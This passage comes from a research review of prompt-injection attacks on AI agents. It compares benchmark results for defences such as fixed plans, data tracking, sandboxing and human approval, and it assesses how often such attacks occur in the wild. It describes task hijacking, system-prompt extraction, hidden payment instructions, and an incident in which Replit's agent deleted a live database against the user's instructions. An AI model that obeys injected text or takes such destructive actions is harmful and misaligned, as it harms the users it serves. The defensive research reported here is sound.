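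Without such training, written warnings and labels are less effective. Ma and colleagues tested repeating the user's request after the untrusted text (the "reminder") and marking that text ("spotlighting"). With either defence, GPT-4o-mini still followed at least 40% of injections.

Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested how well current models rank instructions. A model may refuse an injected instruction only because it recognises the action as harmful, so they chose harmless actions unrelated to the user's request. In one of the 100 scenarios, the user wanted to book a tutoring session and the injected instruction was to add an entry to a health record. The researchers switched off all protections outside the model. An automated attacker then had up to 320 attempts at each scenario.

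| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted for 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted for all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The attacker in this table itself ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When it ran on a weaker Gemini model, Argon resisted all or nearly all of the scenarios for 150 attempts. Across the seven models under attack, average resistance fell from 42.1% with the weakest attacker to 23.1% with the strongest. A resistance figure can therefore become outdated when attackers get access to a better model, even if the defended model has not changed.

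These rates overstate the danger to a deployed product, which would have further protections and whose model might refuse a harmful action. In a separate test, Kurakin and colleagues left Google's other protections on for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the attack succeeded within 25 attempts in six of 80 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark. The attacker, its goals and the number of attempts all differed from the main test, so the improvement can't be attributed to the protections alone. The harmless goals are still relevant because several actions that each look routine can do damage together.

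Researchers cannot easily isolate how much this training reduces performance on honest tasks, because developers rarely publish the same model with and without it. Resisting attacks does not seem to require refusing useful work, since Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 70.2% of the honest tasks in the AutoDojo tests, slightly more than GPT-4o-mini.

### Fixing the plan and tracking data

Another approach limits what untrusted content can change, since the model may misread it. When the bookkeeper asks for a reply to the supplier, a model writes a plan from her request alone, before anything reads the email. The plan might be to find the email, extract the invoice number, look up that invoice, draft an answer and send it to the supplier. A model without tools then reads the email and returns the invoice number. An instruction in the email to fetch the client list has no effect, because the plan contains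 no such step.

A fixed plan does not guarantee correct data. To pay an invoice, for example, the plan needs an account number, and a fraudulent invoice supplies a false one. Data tracking records where each value came from, so the program can reject account numbers from emails and pay only those from the company's supplier records.

CaMeL, which separates the plan from the data and tracks where each value came from, had the best security results in the AutoDojo tests. None of the 389 attack cases succeeded with GPT-4o-mini, and at most 1.8% did with any of the five models. But agents using CaMeL completed 25 to 51 percentage points fewer legitimate tasks than agents without a defence. ROPE accepts a value for a sensitive action only if it can trace the value to the user. On GPT-4o-mini, it let through 4.4% of adaptive attacks and reduced legitimate task completion by about seven percentage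 points. Some of the AutoDojo researchers also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable.

Progent limits which tools the agent may call, using rules that a model derives from the user's request and updates during the task. In the AutoDojo tests, adaptive attacks succeeded in 0.5% to 7.7% of cases, depending on the agent's model. Progent's developers found a similar range of about 0.5% to 4.2%, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). They attacked the model that updates the rules, which is the only part of Progent that does not follow fixed logic.

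How much these designs reduce task completion depends on the task. On the first set of tasks, Progent reduced completion by 4 to 11 points. Ma and colleagues also used a benchmark with more open-ended coding, shopping and everyday errands. On that benchmark, a GPT-4o-mini agent completed 46.7% of benign tasks without a defence, 43.3% with ROPE and 6.7% with Progent. A user who asks an agent to work through a to-do list on a web page has not specified the actions, so the request gives Progent little from which to derive rules.

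These designs work best against task hijacking. They can also prevent some denial of service, because a malicious tool cannot add calls that the plan excludes. However, the tool can still return a very long result. The designs do not help against a crawler or a lying customer, because the program trusts their requests. They also do not guarantee a truthful answer when summarising a web page that contains false information.

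### Least privilege and isolation

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its task requires. Isolation separates the agent from other programs, and users from one another, so that a failure in one place cannot spread. Neither defence depends on recognising an attack, and both can limit all three classes of attack: permission checks stop crawlers from reading other customers' records, quotas and budgets limit denial of service, and a hijacked agent cannot use a tool it does not have. The drawback is a less flexible agent. Kim and colleagues describe this trade-off, in which each increase in flexibility, such as more tools or a longer memory, also gives attackers more to work with.

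*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) measured this trade-off in six coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, all running on the same model, GLM-5.2. The researchers planted misleading material in the agents' working environments, switched one protection on or off at a time, and ran each combination ten times. They checked which harmful effects occurred and which of the user's requirements the agent met.

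| Protection | Harmful effects, off | Harmful effects, on | Requirements met, off | Requirements met, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Restricted file locations | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
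| Limits on external tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Injection filter (one agent) | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |
| Approval of actions | 95.6% | 29.2% | 95.4% | 77.1% |

Each protection was tested with its own tasks and attacks, so the table supports comparisons within a row but not between rows. The attacks were also fixed, and a list of forbidden commands covers only the dangers its author thought of, so the list probably did better here than it would against an adaptive attacker.

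Network isolation disrupted honest work because it needed the same connection as malicious work. Under isolation, agents met 162 fewer requirements, 161 of which involved network access. Treating the project as untrusted lowered the share of requirements met by 20 points, but only because Gemini CLI then refused to start. The other four agents in that comparison still met every requirement.

The averages also hide differences between products. Restricting file locations reduced the rate of harmful effects from 100% to zero in Codex but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code. Rules often covered one way of reaching a file or command but missed another. Operators therefore need to check that the setting is on and test whether the protected action is still possible.

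Many users may not have these protections. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten security mechanisms in 40 coding products and confirmed 205 instances. In 109 of these, the user had to turn the mechanism on.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examine general-purpose assistants with their recommended default settings in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They compare the model to a computer user who might click on anything. An operating system has to protect its files and other users even if that user clicks on something harmful, and they argue that the program around a model should do the same.

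Four open-source agents were each tested against 16 attacks. The attacker could send the agent messages or supply a "skill", an add-on that extends what the agent can do. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

| Agent | Design | Successful attacks | Attacks that applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 16 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a protective container | 11 | 16 |
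| Nanobot | Minimal code | 7 | 15 |
| IronClaw | Security as a main goal | 7 | 12 |

On all four agents, one user could steal another user's data, and an attacker could make the agent send messages to people it should not contact. NemoClaw's container stopped four of the five attacks on the host computer and the agent's own settings. But all five attacks between users or between skills succeeded, because they took place inside the container.

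These tests used a Qwen model, but Pirch and colleagues repeated them on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the attacks still worked, some after changes to the wording. With GPT-5.5, the researchers could not steal another user's data within their token budget. The model's resistance helped prevent this, but the program still had no barrier between the two users.

The researchers propose remedies that are standard in operating systems. Each tool would receive only the data it needs, each skill would have to declare its permissions, and the agent could add to its log but not rewrite it. The researchers did not measure how many legitimate tasks would fail under these restrictions.

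### Human confirmation

The program can pause before a risky action and ask a person to approve it, which mainly limits task hijacking. It can also interrupt a runaway task when the budget runs out, but it does not stop data crawling, because the attacker is the person who approves the requests. As with false screens, the request has to appear where the agent cannot answer it.

The approval results in the HarnessSecurity-Bench table are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about human reviewers because another AI model reviewed the requests. With approval on, harmful effects fell from 95.6% to 29.2% of checks on average, though the results varied widely between agents. Harmful effects occurred in 81.7% of checks in Codex but only 3.3% in Gemini CLI, which still met 94.6% of the user's requirements. Qwen Code had no harmful effects but met only half of the requirements. The same model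 reviewed the requests for all six agents, so the differences probably depend on which actions each agent submitted for approval and how it responded to a refusal.

People find it hardest to resist approving frequent requests without reading them when attacks are rare. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 5,000 is malicious. She would see a malicious request about once every 125 working days, after approving thousands of legitimate ones. Pirch and colleagues call this habit approval fatigue and add that people tend to grant more access than a program needs. If the assistant asked only before payments to new accounts, she might get two requests a week instead of 200.

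Some malicious requests would mislead even an attentive reviewer. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, project documents presented harmful actions as routine maintenance. A reviewer who relies on the same documents may approve these actions for the same reason the agent proposed them.

### Defences that learn from failures

Defenders can adapt too. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HARD, a system that analyses failed runs and has a model revise the defence. HARD can change a written security policy that the agent reads, a set of rules that block actions, or both. The researchers compared it with three handwritten defences, using two kinds of adaptive attack in which the user is the attacker.

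| Defence | Success when the attacker revised one request | Success when the attacker spread the goal over several requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 30.9% |
| OpenClaw Shield | 42.2% | 32.5% |
| SecureClaw | 41.0% | 27.7% |
| ClawKeeper | 30.1% | 24.1% |
| HARD, policy only | 27.7% | 4.8% |
| HARD, policy and rules | 26.5% | 12.1% |

The handwritten defences gave little or no protection. HARD did much better against goals spread over several requests, but a single revised request still succeeded more than a quarter of the time. The agents all completed more than 90% of ordinary tasks.

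Automatic revision can also make a defence too strict. In a separate test with false information in the agent's memory, Ruan and colleagues had different models revise the defence. When GPT-5.5 revised it, attack success fell from 63.9% to 20.3%, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 57.8% to 7.2%. An operator therefore has to test each revision on legitimate tasks before using it.

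### Better training or tighter limits?

Some developers expect better training to make successful prompt injections rare enough to tolerate. Others think the only reliable defence is to limit what an agent can do.

Results from recent models support the first view. Claude Opus 5 withstood all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks collected in a public competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. OpenAI trained an automated attacker at large scale and used it to strengthen GPT-5.6, which *GPT-Red* (2026) describes as "highly robust" to injection. The attacker was trained less on images and on attacks spread over several messages, so GPT-5.6 may be less robust to those.

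Developers can also add safeguards without removing the agent's abilities. In late 2025, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded without added safeguards and 1.4% succeeded with improved ones. For a user whose agent has to browse freely, this approach may work better than a design like CaMeL, which prevented nearly every attack but also kept the agent from doing much of its work.

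One argument for limits is that some attacks still succeed even when the success rate is low. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model in the Google DeepMind tests, still failed in a third of the scenarios when the attacker was persistent and equally capable. Newer models are also not always more robust. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's robustness score for attacks through connected services fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

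Willison (2026) thinks that training has made injection much harder, and cites an assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts. He still advises against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. Even if all future attempts resembled those 6,000, the true success rate could be as high as one in 2,000. An agent that faced 20,000 such attempts a year could then be hijacked ten times, which might be acceptable if the only result was misleading summaries but probably not if it was fraudulent payments.

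A limit can rule out a particular harm no matter how persistent the attacker is. In tests by Zang and colleagues, for example, the permission checks held in every case. But a limit prevents only the harms it covers, and only if the program enforces it on every route an attacker could use. All four agents in the operating-system comparison had some form of protection, but each still let one user read another's data.

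Using both approaches makes sense, but together they can stop fewer attacks than their separate success rates suggest. Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure LLM Agents*, reviewed 247 papers and found current defences to be "weakly compositional", meaning that they do not combine reliably. Three defences that each stop 90% of attacks let only 0.1% through if they fail independently, but 10% if the same attacks defeat all three. A detector and a trained model may well fail on the same convincing text, whereas a payment limit in the bank's software does not depend on either of them.

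## How often do these attacks happen outside the laboratory?

Public records list many demonstrations of attacks on agents but few confirmed victims. Nobody can calculate a reliable rate, because most attacks may go unreported and the records mix four kinds of evidence.

If a researcher makes the bookkeeper's AI assistant send a client list to a test address, this demonstration on a product shows only that the attack is possible. If the vendor confirms the weakness, it becomes a disclosed flaw, and customers were at risk. A fraudster's email with a hidden instruction is malicious content in the wild, which shows that someone has at least attempted the attack. Harm to a victim is confirmed only when someone establishes that the assistant sent the list to the fraudster.

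Researchers often demonstrate these attacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days, and that one of the targets was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Such counts mainly measure how much research people do.

### Incidents with and without an attacker

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and compared each with the most detailed source they could find. They confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. In one of those two, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, according to a headline, but the broadcaster's investigation found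 human error.

Of the 199 incidents that met the criteria, 89 were researchers' demonstrations on shipped products, 72 were cases of real-world harm, 28 came from vendors' own evaluations and 10 were attack campaigns. Only two of the 72 were prompt injections, and 62 had no attacker. In a typical case, the agent did its task but missed an ordinary hazard. For example, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database in July 2025, although the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission.

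Wang and colleagues then rebuilt 96 incidents offline, each with a control version that lacked only the suspected cause. Five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, and in at most 1% of control runs. All five models caused more harm in the versions without an attacker than in those with prompt injection. This makes it plausible that most of the 62 were accidents, though a reconstruction without the company's logs cannot rule out a hidden attacker.

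The ratio of 62 to two still exaggerates the difference, because a company soon notices that its database is gone but may never notice that an agent has sent out a copy.

### How OWASP ranked the risks

OWASP describes its August 2026 list for LLM applications as grounded in "thousands" of real incidents. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, which the list's two leaders published separately from the official list, gives the exact figures (Lambros and Wilson, 2026). They collected 7,714 records, and three language models sorted 6,639 of them into 20 candidate risks. About 95% of the sorted records came from public registers of software flaws, and the rest came from a database of AI-related harms and controversies. Most of the "incidents" are therefore disclosed flaws, which may never have harmed anyone.

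The incident records counted for 25% of the final ranking and a vote among practitioners for 75%. Hundreds of experts contributed to the list as a whole, but only about 29 people answered the survey behind the vote. The incident ranking and the vote ranking hardly agreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was about 0.20, with a margin of error that included zero.

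The weighting explains how prompt injection could stay in first place. Suppose one risk scores 1.0 in the vote and 0.2 in the records, and another has the reverse scores. Their combined scores are 0.80 and 0.40, so the risk that worries practitioners ranks far above the one that dominates the records. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not have made the top ten on the records alone.

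OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which companies work hard to stop injection and so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) goes further and treats the low count as a sign that the defences work. But the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried or victims rarely noticed. Assigning each record to only one category may also have lowered the count, since Lambros and Wilson found that the models had trouble separating injection from the exposure of hidden context because many incidents involve both.

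Unbounded consumption, by contrast, rose from tenth to sixth place on the vote alone. Lambros and Wilson did not use the incident records to rank it because they could not estimate what share of the true cases their sorting had found. Invicti reports that OWASP now stresses how a request that costs the attacker little can cost the victim much more by setting off long reasoning and many tool calls. The new ranking is evidence that practitioners worry more about runaway costs, but not that such attacks have become more common.

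### Injected text on the public web

Researchers can count malicious content directly on public web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injected texts on 9,676 pages. They found another 3,312 through two search engines for internet-connected servers. The table shows the apparent purposes of all 15,387 texts, some of which had more than one.

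| Apparent purpose | Injected texts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 57.8% |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 26.6% |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 20.1% |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17.1% |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 9.9% |
| Obtaining secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 0.1% |

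Much of this text is a response to scraping. Site operators placed about 81% of the injections in the 1.2 billion pages, and the main targets were programs that collect data. Comments and other user posts accounted for less than 2%.

About eight pages per million contained an injection, so an agent that opened 1,000 random pages a day would encounter one roughly every four months. The 13 attempts to obtain secrets or hidden instructions were on ten pages. Even if all ten were among the 1.2 billion pages, the same agent would encounter one only about every 330 years. But agents don't open pages at random, and an attacker can put text where agents are likely to look. The search also didn't cover email.

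Few of the injected texts would have worked. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages with injected text, the models followed it in at most 8% of trials. The highest rate was for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to 0.2–1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure, so how an input module converts a page can affect the risk.

Google searched several monthly versions of the same web archive and found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not report their number or their share of all injections. Google also found pranks, attempts to improve a company's standing in AI answers, and harmless guidance for AI summaries. Attempts to steal data were few and mostly crude, and most commands to delete a user's files seemed to be experiments or jokes. Attempts to obtain secrets or run destructive commands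 were also rare in the collection by Khodayari and colleagues, making up about 1% of it.

Both searches relied on familiar phrases and would have missed attackers who avoided those phrases, which may partly explain why they found little sophistication. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's results with those of the security firm Forcepoint. Neither found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint takes identical templates on several sites as a sign of organised tools. This is weak evidence of organisation, because site owners who want to deter scrapers can copy a well-known text. In the collection by Khodayari and colleagues, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the texts.

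Later reports describe more purposeful attempts. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks. Neither finding shows that anyone lost money.

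### Documented cases in each class

An attempt by Alibaba Cloud came to light in December 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the company said it would stop sending agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions. The prompts were part of its measures against abuse. Although the aim was to collect data, this was task hijacking rather than data crawling, because the company injected text instead of questioning the agents repeatedly. The company confirmed the attempt, but not that any agent disclosed data.

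Hidden instructions are the best-documented kind of data extracted by questioning LLMs. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) lists the 2023 leak of Bing Chat's instructions, which Microsoft confirmed were genuine. It also describes a study in which Yang and colleagues obtained the instructions of 52 of 100 popular apps in OpenAI's GPT Store, despite protections against leaks.

| Class | Demonstration on a product | Disclosed flaw | Content in the wild | Confirmed harm |
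|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data crawling | Instructions of 52 GPT Store apps | Instructions of Bing Chat | Not publicly visible, since the questions go straight to the agent | Leak of Bing Chat's instructions; no documented theft of the records behind an agent |
| Denial of service | Longer reasoning in coding agents | Memory and disk flaws in open-source agents | A web page that never finishes loading | None documented |
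| Task hijacking through text | Posts and false summaries by Operator | EchoLeak | Hidden payment requests; Alibaba Cloud's prompts | Two prompt injections among 72 cases of harm |
| Task hijacking through false screens | A hidden payment form that Operator submitted | None documented | None documented | None documented |

Google found a site whose owner had used an injected instruction to send AI visitors to an endless web page, apparently to waste their resources. This denial of service is a defence against scraping, but an honest user's agent could follow the same instruction. "None documented" means that no case appears in the public sources discussed here. A company may know of cases it has not published.

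### Why the counts mislead

The number of known attacks is too low for several reasons. Users may not notice a hijacked agent's side task, or a large bill when the agent's answer is correct. Even an operator who notices the bill may not suspect an attack. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security points out in a ReversingLabs article that an attacker and an agent caught in a loop can exhaust a budget in the same way. Growth in legitimate use can also look similar in a monthly total.

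Vendors decide which attacks on their services become public. Microsoft reported that nobody had exploited EchoLeak outside a test. Microsoft had better access to the evidence than any outsider, but it also had a reason to want that conclusion. A small company that runs its own agent may have neither the staff to investigate an incident nor a reason to report it.

Commercial interests can also inflate the numbers. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes* (Cross, 2026) cites a survey by the security vendor IRONSCALES of 501 US technology and security professionals. It found that most enterprises deploying agents had already had a security incident involving one. An "incident" need not involve an attacker, as the 62 accidents in Wang and colleagues' collection show, so the survey is not comparable with counts of attacks. Security firms also have a stake in OWASP's work: an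 OWASP announcement (2026) names several as sponsors, and Wilson, who founded the list, is an executive at the security company Exabeam. These interests are another reason not to treat OWASP's ranking as a measure of how often attacks occur, although they do not make it wrong.

### Finding the entry point afterwards

An attack can also go uncounted because nobody can establish how it began. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, use GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that writes research reports, as an example. If a user complains that a report contains false information, the model may have invented it, or an attacker may have altered a web page or a document in the user's collection.

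The program's log records the research plan and the pages the program visited. This is enough to rule out the model and the web pages, but not to find where in the code the false document entered. The source code contains 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside content. Even after using the log to exclude irrelevant calls, the analyst would have to inspect 1,518, which would take hours.

Cai and colleagues built Origin, a tool that traces how data moves through the source code and groups functions by what they do, such as reading a web page or recalling a memory. The analyst first asks which functions could have passed data from the suspected source to the model, then traces one path in detail. This method led to the correct entry point in all eight test incidents, which covered five applications. The first step alone reduced the part of the data-flow map the analyst had to inspect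 by 64% to 94%.

In one incident, an attacker's chat message entered the agent's memory during one session, and the agent retrieved it for another user in a second session. The analyst traced each session separately and found that both used the same table of stored conversations, which connected the harm to the attacker's message.

Finding the entry point does not always identify the malicious content. In the GPT-Researcher case, the entry point was the call that loads documents, and the collection might contain hundreds of them. If the program logged the file names, the user could delete the poisoned file. Otherwise, the developers learn only where to add a log entry.

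Origin is also designed for applications whose code fixes the order of the steps. It does not cover agents such as OpenClaw, whose model chooses each next step, because the source code alone does not show which tool supplied the malicious content. Operators of these agents can record where each text came from when it enters the context. The bookkeeper's assistant, for example, could log the sender and identifier of every email it opens. Fuller logs would make tracing easier, but Cai and colleagues note that developers sometimes disable complete logging because it slows the program down or raises privacy concerns.
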